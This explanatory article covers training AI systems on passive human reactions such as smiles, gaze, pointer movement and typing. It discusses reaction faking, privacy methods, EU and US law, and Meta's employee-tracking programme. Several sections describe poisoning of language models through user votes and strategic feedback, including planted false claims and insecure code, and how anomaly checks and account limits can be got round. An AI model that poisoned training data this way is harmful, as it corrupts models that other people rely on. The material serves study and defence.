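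Software followed 512 points on each face and measured how much they moved in the two seconds around each key press. Trainers who thought their faces counted moved their mouths more. When there was a leaderboard, they also moved their upper cheeks and foreheads more. The leaderboard itself increased movement across almost the whole face. The published maps show where these differences were statistically significant, but not how large they were.

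The researchers then trained a neural network to predict, from the same two seconds of video, which key the trainer had pressed. They always tested it on people whose recordings were not in its training data. The last column of the table applies the exchange rate for noisy labels and treats key presses as clean labels.

| Trainers | People | Accuracy | Faces worth one key press |
|---|---|---|---|
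| Keys only | 109 | 66% | 10 |
| Asked to use their faces | 100 | 70% | 6 |
| Leaderboard | 135 | 73% | 5 |
| Leaderboard and asked to use their faces | 154 | 78% | 3 |

Guessing would have been right about half the time. Asking for expressions raised accuracy by 4 or 5 percentage points, and the leaderboard raised it by 7 or 8. The published tests compare each group with guessing rather than with the other groups, so the smaller differences are uncertain. The groups with a leaderboard were also larger, which would have helped if each group had its own network. Still, people's faces plausibly reveal more when they care about the result, whether or not they know anyone is using their expressions.

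The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of knowing. Every trainer, including those in the keys-only group, had agreed to be filmed and sat in front of a camera. Those asked to use their faces were told to pose, not just informed, so their extra accuracy came from adding deliberate facial expressions to their key presses.

Li and colleagues also replayed the recorded games, replacing each key press with the network's guess from the person's face. A simulated character scored around 10 points when it learned from the faces of the group that had both the leaderboard and the instruction to pose, compared with around 20 when it learned from key presses reduced to positive or negative. Finishing a level earns 100 points, so neither did well. In the other three groups, learning from faces was only slightly better than learning from random feedback, so the only facial expressions that helped much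 were partly posed.

To avoid such performances, Cui and colleagues told participants in the EMPATHIC study only that the recordings were for research, and debriefed them afterwards. Smiles were a poor guide to good events in that study, whereas the museum's trainers had been told to signal good events by smiling.

A system trained on posed faces could fail when people stop posing. Suppose that trainers pose at first, smiling after 60% of good moves and 10% of bad ones, so the system learns that a smile multiplies the odds of approval by 6. A month later they have stopped posing, and they smile after 30% of good moves and 15% of bad ones, so a smile should only double the odds. Starting from even odds, the system would put the odds of approval after three independent smiles at 216 to 1, when the correct odds are 8 to 1.

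### Holding back

People who dislike being recorded may hide their reactions. If they hide all kinds equally, the developer mainly loses data. Someone who suppresses half of their smiles might smile after 15% of good events and 7.5% of bad ones. Each remaining smile still doubles the odds that the event was good, but the developer needs more time to collect the same amount of evidence.

Selective hiding does more damage to the data. If users cover the camera whenever they ask about debts or an illness, there will be no recorded reactions to those answers, and weighting can't restore them. A user who hides only frowns, out of politeness, will look more satisfied than they are.

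People can also have a financial reason to keep a straight face. In 2014, the Teatreneu comedy club in Barcelona replaced its entry fee with a charge per laugh. According to The Independent's *The comedy club using facial recognition software to charge per laugh*, tablets on the backs of the seats recorded the audience, and each laugh cost €0.30, up to a maximum of €24. Engadget's *Barcelona comedy club only makes you pay for the jokes you laugh* (2014) reports that the software detected smiles, so people could be charged for smiling without laughing.

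Chortle's *The comedy club that charges by the laugh* (2014) reports the club's claim that it earned an average of €6 more per person than before. That equals 20 laughs beyond the number needed to match the old ticket price, so the audience evidently didn't suppress every laugh. But the figure comes from the club, which was getting a lot of publicity from the scheme, and people who choose such a show may enjoy running up a bill. The Independent adds that it was unclear which software the club used or how accurate it was. To measure how much laughter people suppressed, the club would have needed a second audience that saw the same show at a fixed price.

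### Faking to steer the system

Cui and colleagues warn that people who know a system adapts to their reactions may change those reactions to manipulate it, which could harm others. Their example is a robot that has to move through busy hospital walkways. A visitor who wanted a quiet corridor could scowl whenever the robot passed, until it learned to take a longer route with urgent supplies.

People can distort their feedback without being malicious. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that people give feedback strategically once they understand how the developer combines it. Standard preference training behaves roughly like a Borda count, a voting system that gives an option one point for every alternative ranked below it. Voters can help their favourite by ranking its strongest rival last, even if they quite like the rival. Similarly, a reader could frown at a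 good answer because it competes with one they like better.

People can also gain by exaggerating when a system averages their inferred preferences. Suppose an office heating system infers from five people's shivering and fanning that they would like 19, 20, 20, 21 and 23 degrees, and sets the temperature to the average, 20.6. If the person who wants 23 exaggerates their shivering so that the system infers 35, the average rises to 23.

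Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that a single strategic person can do far more damage than this, in the worst case making the policy learned by one existing method almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, one person disagrees with everybody else and overstates a preference about a feature that no one actually cares about. The proof doesn't show how often such damage would happen, but it does show that developers can't assume one person's feedback can never matter much.

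In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested deliberate poisoning, the planting of harmful examples in training data. Their attacker was an ordinary user who could only write prompts and vote on a language model's answers. Training on those votes made models with 7 billion parameters repeat false claims and write insecure code, without a noticeable loss of general ability. The attack worked with two training methods, DPO and KTO.

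Those votes were explicit, so it is uncertain how well faked reactions would work. An attacker would have to produce the right reaction at the right moment many times, and the reaction mapping would misread some of them. Pointer movements are easier to fake than faces, because a program can generate them. Posed expressions may also have more effect than natural ones. If faked faces were as readable as those of the museum's posing trainers, each would move an average by 20–25% more than a face from the matching group that wasn't asked to pose.

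### What the defences can stop

Pooling reactions from many people dilutes a fake only if enough honest people have reacted to similar answers. Ten faked smiles hardly matter among 10,000 reactions to answers about recipes, but they make up half the data if only ten other people have reacted to answers about a small local company. One of the false claims that Hillel and colleagues planted was about a made-up animal, so no honest user would have given feedback on it. They also cite research suggesting that poisoning depends on the number of malicious examples rather than their share. If so, more honest data would help less than expected. However, in one set of their experiments, 200 of the 2,000 examples were malicious, a far larger share than one person could supply to a popular chatbot.

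Limiting the number of reactions accepted from each account stops an attacker with one account from flooding the data. If 1,000 honest users supply 10 reactions each and an attacker supplies 5,000, a third of the data is fake. A limit of 10 reactions per account cuts that to 0.1%, but an attacker with 500 accounts can still make a third of the data fake. The limit loses less information than the number of discarded reactions suggests, because reactions from the same person share errors. If a person supplies 97 reactions and their errors have a correlation of 0.05, the first 20 carry about 60% of the information in all 97.

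A developer can also replace the average with the median, the middle value. The office would then stay at 20 degrees however much one person exaggerated their shivering. But the median doesn't account for how strongly people feel, so the office would also stay at 20 if that person were ill and badly needed the warmth. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that this kind of trade-off can't be avoided entirely. With k people, any method that never gives anyone a reason to misreport will, in the worst case, deliver at most 1/k of the best achievable average benefit. Their median-based method does better under extra assumptions, but it leaves a small incentive to misreport and needs plenty of data from each person.

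Anomaly checks look for people whose feedback seems wrong. A proof in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits what a careful faker can do against one such check. The system keeps its own estimate of the true value, which is wrong by σ on average, and gives less weight to people whose feedback is too far from it. An honest person who reports the true value will be σ away from the estimate. A faker who stays equally close on average can be at most

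σ + σ = 2σ

from the truth, because the feedback is σ from the estimate and the estimate is σ from the truth.

The paper concludes that such a faker is effectively harmless, but this holds only if σ is small. On a scale from −1 to 1, a σ of 0.1 limits the average distortion to 0.2, while a σ of 0.5 allows a distortion of 1, enough to make a neutral answer look perfect. If honest reactions miss the true value by η on average, the check has to tolerate that noise too, which raises the limit to 2σ + η. The limit also applies to each person separately, so many fakers who push in the same direction can still move the average across people.

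*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) calculates guarantees against attackers who adapt during training and tests them on a simple reward model that learns from helpfulness scores. A guarantee for that model wouldn't cover a reaction mapping, which adds another place where an attacker can interfere.

Anomaly checks can also exclude honest people. Suppose 1% of users fake their reactions, and a check catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of everyone else. Only about 15% of the flagged users would be fakers. The rest might include people with Parkinson's disease, whose faces move very little. If most users exaggerate or hold back their reactions in the same way, none of these defences will help, because the altered reactions will look normal.

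### Does consent make the data worse?

If knowing about the training changes people's reactions, asking for their consent could spoil the data. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Reactions are most informative when people are unselfconscious.
2. Valid consent requires people to know that their reactions train a system.
3. Knowing this changes their reactions.
4. Therefore, reactions from people who have consented are less informative.

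The museum results seem to contradict the first premise, since facial expressions predicted key presses better when trainers used them on purpose. But a key press is a deliberate judgement, and unselfconscious reactions would be most valuable where they differ from what people say, as when someone politely gives a dull answer a thumbs-up. Measuring how well faces predict key presses can't reveal that advantage. The premise may well be true only of opinions that people keep to themselves.

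The second premise requires people to know about the recording when they agree to it, but not to think about it every time they react. A user could consent in advance to being recorded on ten days a year, which the developer would choose at random. The chance of being recorded on any given day would be under 3%, so users would have little reason to perform. Some might still behave as if the camera were always on, and a camera light would reveal which days were being recorded. Random sampling would probably work better for pointer logs, which have no light. EMPATHIC's participants also agreed to recording without knowing its exact purpose, but the researchers could explain everything at the end of the session. A product that records indefinitely has no natural time for such an explanation.

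The third premise is strong enough only if the change lasts. People may get used to a camera, and exaggeration seems especially likely to fade because it takes effort. In the museum, key presses became much less frequent after the early part of the session, and the researchers skipped a practice round partly because they feared that trainers would tire of making faces. People may keep suppressing their reactions for as long as they feel uncomfortable, and may keep faking them for as long as they benefit from it. Neither a 15-minute session nor EMPATHIC's single visit can show what happens over weeks.

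Even if all three premises are true, collecting more data might make up for the loss. If awareness lowered a mapping's accuracy from 64% to 61%, about 60% more reactions would be enough, provided that the extra errors were random. The existing results also come from people who knew they were being recorded. The workers in IFLLM had to calibrate the eye tracker in every session, so they could hardly have missed the camera, and the 64% already reflects much of any accuracy lost to awareness.

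Refusals to be recorded may be a bigger problem than self-consciousness. If people who distrust a chatbot are less likely to agree, the recorded reactions will make the chatbot look better than it is, even if those reactions are natural. A developer could check for this by comparing the explicit ratings of people who agreed with those of people who refused.

A developer can measure the effect of awareness without deceiving anyone. For users who have agreed to recording, the developer could show a reminder of the recording before a random half of sessions, and ask for a rating after a few sessions with the reminder and a few without. If the mapping predicted those ratings less accurately after a reminder, even several weeks later, the third premise would have good support.

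## Privacy, consent and the law

People who agree to let a chatbot learn from their smiles may not realise how much else the recordings can reveal. Researchers have used similar data to work out who somebody is, how old they are and whether they might be ill.

### What else the recordings show

Movement data can identify people. In 2023, Vivek Nair and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published a study of 55,541 people who had played Beat Saber, a virtual-reality game about slicing flying blocks. They trained a program on about five minutes of head and hand movement from each player. From another 100 seconds of movement, the program picked the right player out of all 55,541 players 94% of the time, and from ten seconds, 73% of the time. Office workers are probably harder to identify from their mouse movements, because a mouse records far less than a headset and two hand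 controllers, and because the players were all doing the same thing.

Typing rhythm is weaker but still useful evidence of identity. *TypeNet*, a neural network that Alejandro Acien and colleagues described in 2021, compares a sample of about 50 keystrokes with a few earlier samples. On ordinary keyboards, it wrongly rejected 2.2% of genuine typists and accepted 2.2% of impostors. That may be accurate enough to check that an account's owner is the person typing, but not to identify one person in a large group, because about 2,200 of every 100,000 strangers would also match. Someone who also knew the typist's town and employer could narrow the list a great deal.

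The same keystrokes can contain signs of illness. In 2016, Luca Giancardo and colleagues measured how long 85 people, about half of whom had early Parkinson's disease, held down each key. An index based on these times scored a randomly chosen patient higher than a randomly chosen healthy person 81% of the time.

A detector like this could do harm even though it is often wrong. Suppose a company screens 100,000 users, 1% of whom have Parkinson's disease. Its detector catches 70% of the patients and wrongly flags 15% of everyone else, so it flags 700 patients and 14,850 people without the disease. An insurer that bought the list would be wrong about 95% of the people on it. The other 5% would lose control over who knows they have the disease, and some of them wouldn't yet know it themselves.

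Slow reading can reveal that someone is dyslexic. Mattias Nilsson Benfatto and colleagues reported in 2016 that they had tracked the eyes of 185 schoolchildren reading a short text. Their classifier separated children at high risk of dyslexia from those at low risk with 96% accuracy. A chatbot company would be less accurate with its own users, because the study's two groups already differed clearly and its tracker was much more precise than a webcam.

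Some results for the voice are much weaker than they first looked. During the pandemic, several groups claimed that software could detect COVID-19 from a cough or a spoken sentence. Harry Coppock and colleagues tested this on recordings from 67,842 people and published the results in 2024. The software scored the infected person higher than the uninfected one in about 85% of pairs, but in only 62% when the two people had similar symptoms. It had mostly detected symptoms, which were more common among infected people, and a short questionnaire would have worked just as well.

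Pointer movements can also suggest a person's age and gender. Luis Leiva and colleagues demonstrated this in 2021 and wrote a browser extension that disguises the movements. A gaze log like IFLLM's reveals people's interests without a classifier, since it shows, for example, who lingered over a paragraph about bankruptcy.

Sensors also record people who have not consented. A laptop camera in a kitchen films whoever walks past, and its microphone picks up visitors' coughs as well as the owner's. In 2020, researchers at Northeastern University and Imperial College London played television programmes to smart speakers and found that the speakers repeatedly started recording when nobody had said the wake word. Bystanders also make the labels less reliable, because the system may count a child's laugh as approval of the answer on the screen. Discarding any recording with a second face or voice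 is therefore in the developer's own interest, but the software has to analyse the bystander briefly to detect them.

### Keeping the recording on the device

Privacy protection can start on the person's own device, which extracts what training needs from the sensor data and discards the rest. IFLLM (Chang et al.) did this, keeping estimated gaze positions but no video.

Storing gaze and pointer records instead of video greatly reduces the amount of data kept. One minute of colour video at 640 by 480 pixels and 30 frames per second contains about 1.7 billion brightness values. A minute of gaze and pointer records, taken ten times per second with two coordinates and a character position for each of the two signals, contains 3,600 numbers, from which nobody can reconstruct a face or a room.

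But the 3,600 numbers are the kind of data that might reveal dyslexia, and they still show which passages a person read. A developer could send less data by running the whole reaction mapping on the device, since IFLLM's random forest is small enough for any phone to evaluate in an instant. The phone would then send only a single bit, such as 1 for "first answer better".

This limits what the developer can do later. It can't test a better set of features without the traces, or rerun the recordings through better eye-tracking software without the video. Errors also become harder to find, since a single bit doesn't show that the reader had leaned back from the camera. Users usually have to take the company's word that the video stays on the device.

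### Sending updates instead of data

A reaction mapping that runs on the phone may also have to be trained there. Google researchers introduced a way to do this, called federated learning, in 2016, and Google later used it for its phone keyboard. A server sends the current model to many devices. Each device trains it on its own data and sends back only the change in the weights. The server averages the changes, counting those from devices with more data more heavily, and sends out the new model.

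The data never leave the phone, but a change in the weights can give them away. Take a very simple mapping that estimates the probability p that a reader liked an answer:

p = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

Here x₁ is the extra time spent on the answer, x₂ is the share of it that the person read, and the weights w₁, w₂ and b are what the model learns. If y is 1 for a liked answer and 0 for a disliked one, the gradient, which determines the change in the weights, is

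(p − y)x₁, (p − y)x₂ and (p − y)

Suppose the reader spent 12 extra seconds on the answer, read 75% of it and liked it, and the model had estimated p = 0.6. The phone then sends −4.8, −0.3 and −0.4. The server divides the first two numbers by the third and recovers the reader's exact data, 12 and 0.75. The minus sign in the third shows that the reader liked the answer.

If the phone averages many reactions together, recovering any one of them is much harder because the server sees only the mixture. But averaging doesn't guarantee privacy. Ligeng Zhu and colleagues showed in 2019 that an attacker can sometimes reconstruct whole training images from a neural network's gradients.

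Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server. Suppose one phone has an update of −4.8. It agrees on a random number with a second phone, say 31, and adds it to its update before sending. The second phone subtracts 31 from its own update. Neither number the server receives reveals a phone's update, but their sum is correct. Real systems do this with many phones at once and must handle phones that disconnect partway through. The sum can still expose someone whose data are very unusual, a problem that differential privacy addresses.

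### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change what anybody else sees. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed it in 2006. Let M be a procedure with some randomness in it, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data. M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ exp(ε) × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

Here ε is the privacy loss, not the flip rate it stood for in robust DPO. If ε is 0, each output has the same probability whatever the person did, so the output reveals nothing about them and is useless. Larger values give more accurate results but less privacy.

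Randomised response is the simplest example. Stanley Warner invented it in 1965, before the definition existed, for surveys with embarrassing questions. Suppose a phone has to report whether its owner smiled at an answer. It flips a virtual coin and reports the truth if the coin lands heads. If it lands tails, the phone flips again and reports "smile" for heads and "no smile" for tails, whatever the owner did. The report is therefore true with a probability of 0.75.

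A report of a smile is three times as likely if the owner smiled as if they didn't, so exp(ε) = 3 and ε is about 1.1. Seeing the report can raise someone's odds that the owner smiled from even to at most 3 to 1, and the owner can always attribute the report to the coin flip.

The developer can still estimate how many people smiled. If the true share is q, the expected share of reported smiles is

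0.75q + 0.25(1 − q) = 0.25 + 0.5q

If 40% of 10,000 phones report a smile, the estimate for q is (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.5, or 30%. Its standard error is about 1 percentage point, roughly twice what it would be if every phone reported its true result.

Passive labels are noisy before the phone flips any coins, and the two kinds of error compound. IFLLM's best labels had a flip rate of about 0.36. After randomised response, a label is wrong if exactly one of the two steps flipped it:

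0.36 × 0.75 + 0.64 × 0.25 = 0.43

Accuracy falls from 64% to 57%. By the exchange rate for noisy labels, it now takes about 51 noisy labels to match one clean label, instead of 13. The table gives the result for other values of ε, assuming the added flips are independent of the existing errors.

| Privacy loss ε | Flips added by the phone | Accuracy of the final label | Labels worth one clean label |
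|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0% | 64% | 13 |
| 4 | 2% | 63.5% | 14 |
| 2 | 12% | 60.7% | 22 |
| 1.1 | 25% | 57% | 51 |
| 0.5 | 38% | 53.4% | 213 |

The phone flips labels at random and at an exactly known rate, so these errors are much easier to correct than a webcam's.

Repeated reports weaken the protection. If a user dislikes ten similar answers and the phone randomises each report separately, eight of the ten reports might be "no smile". The odds that the user tends to dislike such answers then rise to 3⁶, or 729 to 1. Formally, the privacy losses add up, so ten reports at 1.1 each total 11, which guarantees almost no privacy. Randomisation also hides only the reaction. If the phone sends the question and the answer too, the company still knows that the user asked about a lump.

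A company can get the same ε with far less noise if people trust it, or a secure aggregation system, to add up their true reactions and randomise only the total. In the example with 10,000 phones, the estimated number of smiles has a random error of about 87 with randomised response, but only about 1.3 if noise is added once to the true total at the same ε. For training, the usual version limits the size of each person's update and adds noise to the sum. This seems the better choice for passive feedback, because its labels are already so noisy that they would be of little use if many more were flipped.

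### The European rules

European law regulates emotion recognition, personal data and access to people's devices separately, so one smile can fall under all of these rules.

Article 3(39) of the EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, according to Bird & Bird's *What is an Emotion Recognition System under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*.

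Recital 18, in the Act's preamble, lists examples of emotions, including happiness, anger, satisfaction and amusement. The last two are very close to what a reaction mapping is meant to detect. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* notes that the list isn't exhaustive, and that the Act treats readily apparent expressions and physical states separately. Software that only registers that someone is smiling, or that a driver is tired, is therefore not recognising emotions, but using the smile to infer how the person feels is emotion recognition. The European Commission's guidelines on the Act's prohibitions take the same view of apparent expressions, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025).

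The Act defines biometric data broadly. AI Laws' *Teaching without emotions* explains that the definition includes data about behaviour and doesn't require that the data identify anyone, but that inferring emotions from text doesn't count as using biometric data. HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports that the guidelines do count inferring emotions from keystrokes, posture or movement. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Act means.

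Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act has prohibited the use of AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Lawmakers based the ban partly on the scientific dispute about facial expressions. Global Workplace Law & Policy's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (2025) notes that Recital 44 cites the "limited reliability" of such systems. The Act's definition of emotion recognition also covers inferring intentions, but the ban mentions only emotions, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* concludes that inferring intentions seems to fall outside it.

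Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(3) of the EU AI Act has required anyone using a permitted emotion recognition system to tell the people exposed to it. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* says that this duty covers both live systems and those that analyse recordings afterwards. It adds that the notice needn't explain the system's purpose, so "this app reads emotions" could satisfy the AI Act without mentioning training. William Fry's *Part 2 AI Act Articles 50(3) and 50(4) Transparency Obligations* suggests a prominent pop-up before a video game that tracks emotions, and notes that the duty applies whether or not the system counts as high-risk.

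**High-risk duties.** Emotion recognition that isn't banned is generally high-risk. The provider will have to manage risks, check the training data, keep logs and technical documents, allow for human oversight and test the system's accuracy. The AI Omnibus, an amending law, postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those in biometrics, employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under EU safety legislation (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

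The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, attributes the delay to technical standards and member states' preparations running late. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, and kept the workplace ban. It also lets more developers process sensitive data to find and correct bias, in exceptional cases where this is strictly necessary. A developer testing whether a smile detector works for people with Parkinson's disease could need that permission, because the test requires a record of who has the disease.

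The Act exempts AI systems that exist solely for scientific research, so a university could repeat the EMPATHIC experiments in Europe without meeting these duties. It would still have to follow data protection law.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for any use of personal data, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own. The company must also explain its purposes, so a notice that satisfies the AI Act without mentioning training would fail under the GDPR. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. The GDPR has no explicit rule for what happens to a model already trained on a person's smile when that person withdraws consent, and removing one smile's influence from a trained model is hard.

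Sensitive data get extra protection, usually through a requirement for explicit consent. The GDPR is narrower than the AI Act here, because it counts biometric data as sensitive only when the purpose is to identify someone uniquely, which a smile score doesn't do. Health data are always sensitive, however, and in 2022 the Court of Justice held that data can also count as sensitive if they reveal sensitive facts indirectly. A company that searched its typing logs for signs of Parkinson's disease would be processing health data. The law is less clear about a company that holds the same logs but doesn't search them for such signs.

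The ePrivacy Directive, which requires consent for most cookies, also applies to device sensors. Under Article 5(3), a company needs consent to read information from someone's device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the person has asked for. In 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, adopted guidelines that apply this rule to information from a device's own sensors and to results that the device calculates and then sends to a server. Sending one bit instead of a video is much better for the user, but the company still needs consent under the same rule. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed moving part of this rule into the GDPR, in a bill separate from the AI Omnibus.

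### The American states

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so the rules depend on the state. Illinois has the strictest biometric law, passed in 2008. It covers fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of the iris, retina, or hand or face geometry. Before collecting any of these, a company must explain in writing what it collects, why and for how long, and obtain a written release. People can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it was reckless or acted on purpose. Since 2024, a person can recover this only once, rather than for every scan.

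In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that Illinois's biometric privacy law doesn't cover face data that can't identify anyone. Software that measures a smile usually starts by locating points on the face, which sounds like a scan of face geometry under that law. But a company that keeps no template of the face has a good defence under the ruling, although Illinois courts could read the law differently.

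Texas also requires notice and consent, but only its attorney general can sue. The penalty is up to $25,000 per violation, and in 2024 Meta agreed to pay $1.4 billion to settle a case about face recognition in photographs. Since January 2026, the Texas law has exempted AI development and training, unless the system is used to identify particular people. Reaction mappings fit that exemption almost perfectly. Washington's biometric law also focuses on identification. California's privacy law counts keystroke patterns as biometric information if they contain identifying details. It mostly gives people rights to be told about data collection and to have their data deleted, rather than requiring consent first.

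### Three cases

In the EU, a chatbot website needs its users' consent under the ePrivacy Directive before it sends their pointer movements to a server to predict which answers they preferred. The browser needs the pointer's position for scrolling, but the chatbot works without the log leaving the computer. The GDPR also applies if the company can link the log to a person, for instance through an account.

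The EU AI Act probably doesn't treat inferring preferences from pointer movements as emotion recognition, because preferring one answer to another is not obviously an emotion or an intention. Using the same log to detect irritation would count as emotion recognition, and doing so at work would be illegal. In the US, biometric laws are unlikely to matter unless the company uses the movements to recognise people. The pointer is therefore the easiest sensor to use legally. It also produced IFLLM's most useful labels, so developers have little reason to start with facial data.

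Suppose a company's app uses the webcam on a home computer to score the user's smiles and sends the scores back as training labels. The app is probably an emotion recognition system, because the scores are meant to show satisfaction. The company must already inform the user, and from December 2027 it will have to meet the high-risk duties. It also needs consent to take the scores from the device. In Illinois, a careful company would also get the written release, regardless of the appeals court's ruling.

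A flatmate's privacy is harder to protect than the user's. If the app also scores the flatmate's face, the duty to inform extends to the flatmate, and the user can't consent on their behalf. Discarding every frame with two faces comes closest to solving this, but the software must first detect the second face.

Using the same smile score at work is probably illegal throughout the EU. The ban has no exception for consent, and promising to use the scores only for training doesn't help either. A developer could argue that a reaction mapping like EMPATHIC's isn't emotion recognition because it never names an emotion. This argument has some merit, since the definition depends on the system's purpose. But a reward inferred from a person's face estimates how satisfied that person is, and satisfaction is on the recital's list. No court seems to have decided the point, and few companies will want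 to test it when the fine can reach 7% of turnover.

The ban covers workplaces and schools, which are some of the most promising places to collect reactions. The developers who used Google's coding assistant were at work, as are many chatbot users, and pupils use tutoring programs at school. In Europe, facial feedback will have to come mainly from people's free time, and what pleases them then may not reliably show what helps them work.

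### Meta's recording of its own staff

The largest known recent attempt to turn ordinary computer use into training data was Meta's Model Capability Initiative (MCI), which the company told its US employees about in April 2026. The software records mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots. It runs only on approved programs and websites, according to The Next Web's *Meta is installing tracking software on employees' computers*. These include Google, LinkedIn and Wikipedia, according to TechTarget's *Meta's AI training with keystrokes*.

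MCI collects demonstrations rather than reactions because Meta wanted its AI agents to learn how people choose from menus and use keyboard shortcuts. But the same sensors could also record reactions. If an employee used an AI assistant while MCI was running, the log could show them deleting its answer, and only the company's policy would stop someone from using the deletion as a label. Meta said it would use the data only for training.

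When an employee asked about opting out, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, replied, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop," according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. Gmail was on the approved list, and Bosworth advised people with concerns not to check personal email at work. That advice would not have helped anyone who wrote to them, since a screenshot of an inbox also records the senders.

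Meta did not install MCI in Europe, which Platformer attributes to European privacy law and worker protections. The more likely obstacle is the GDPR, under which an employee's consent to an employer's request seldom counts as freely given. The AI Act's ban on inferring emotions would not have stopped MCI, which infers none. In the US, TechTarget lists Connecticut and Delaware among the states where employers must give written notice of electronic monitoring, a much weaker requirement than consent.

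Staff objected at once. The same week, Meta confirmed that it would lay off 10% of its workforce, and some employees suspected they were training their replacements. In May, flyers calling the program an "Employee Data Extraction Factory" appeared in several US offices, as The Next Web's *Meta employees protest new mouse-tracking software days before mass layoffs* (2026) reports. More than 1,800 employees eventually signed a petition against the program.

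In June, Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and apply for an exemption, according to Entrepreneur's *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees*. One employee's analysis of MCI's log files, done with Anthropic's Claude, suggested that the software also recorded the clipboard, the websites people visited and the times when their computers slept. Meta's managers disputed this, but IBTimes UK's *Meta Isn't Scrapping Its Controversial Employee Tracking Programme* says they gave no detailed technical explanation.

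Mint's *'Eye of Sauron', 'super uncomfortable'* reports that Bosworth had assured staff that this was "tightly controlled data", but it later emerged that anyone in the company could access it. Meta discovered the flaw on 18 June and its first repair failed, according to Outlook Business' *Meta suspends internal AI training programme amid privacy breach*. The exposed material reportedly included private conversations, transcriptions and information about people's performance. Tom's Hardware's *Meta pauses mandatory AI training program that tracked employee keystrokes* reproduces Meta's statement to Business Insider that it had no sign of employees improperly accessing any data. Washenko (2026) reported in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* that Meta had paused the program by 22 June.

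MCI was still suspended in mid-September. According to *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (Mathur, 2026), Meta has not cancelled it, and taking part would be optional if it came back. It is unclear whether the data were useful. NDTV's *Meta Was Collecting Employee Data To Train Its AI* reports that a manager said in July that Meta had not used them for its latest models, while Bosworth told staff the same month that they had been more useful than expected. Both statements could be true if Meta had used the data only in experiments, but the company has not explained.

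A system that collected reactions could have been much less exposed to such a leak. An agent learning to use menus has to see the screen, so the recordings must contain whatever was on it. A label for an answer needs only a few dozen numbers, or a single bit, and a leak of those would have embarrassed hardly anybody. That advantage depends on the company discarding the rest of the data, and a company that hopes to find new uses for it later has a reason to keep it.

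Meta has also patented a way to read emotion from the voice. *Meta Patent Tracks Emotions, Could Impact Ads* (MediaPost, 2026) describes a device that would record and transcribe speech, and an AI program that would analyse the tone, pace, pauses and breathing as well as the words. Companies patent many things they never build, so this may never become a product. If Meta did sell such a device in the EU, it would have to tell people that the device reads their emotions, and nobody could use it to read employees' emotions except for medical or safety reasons.
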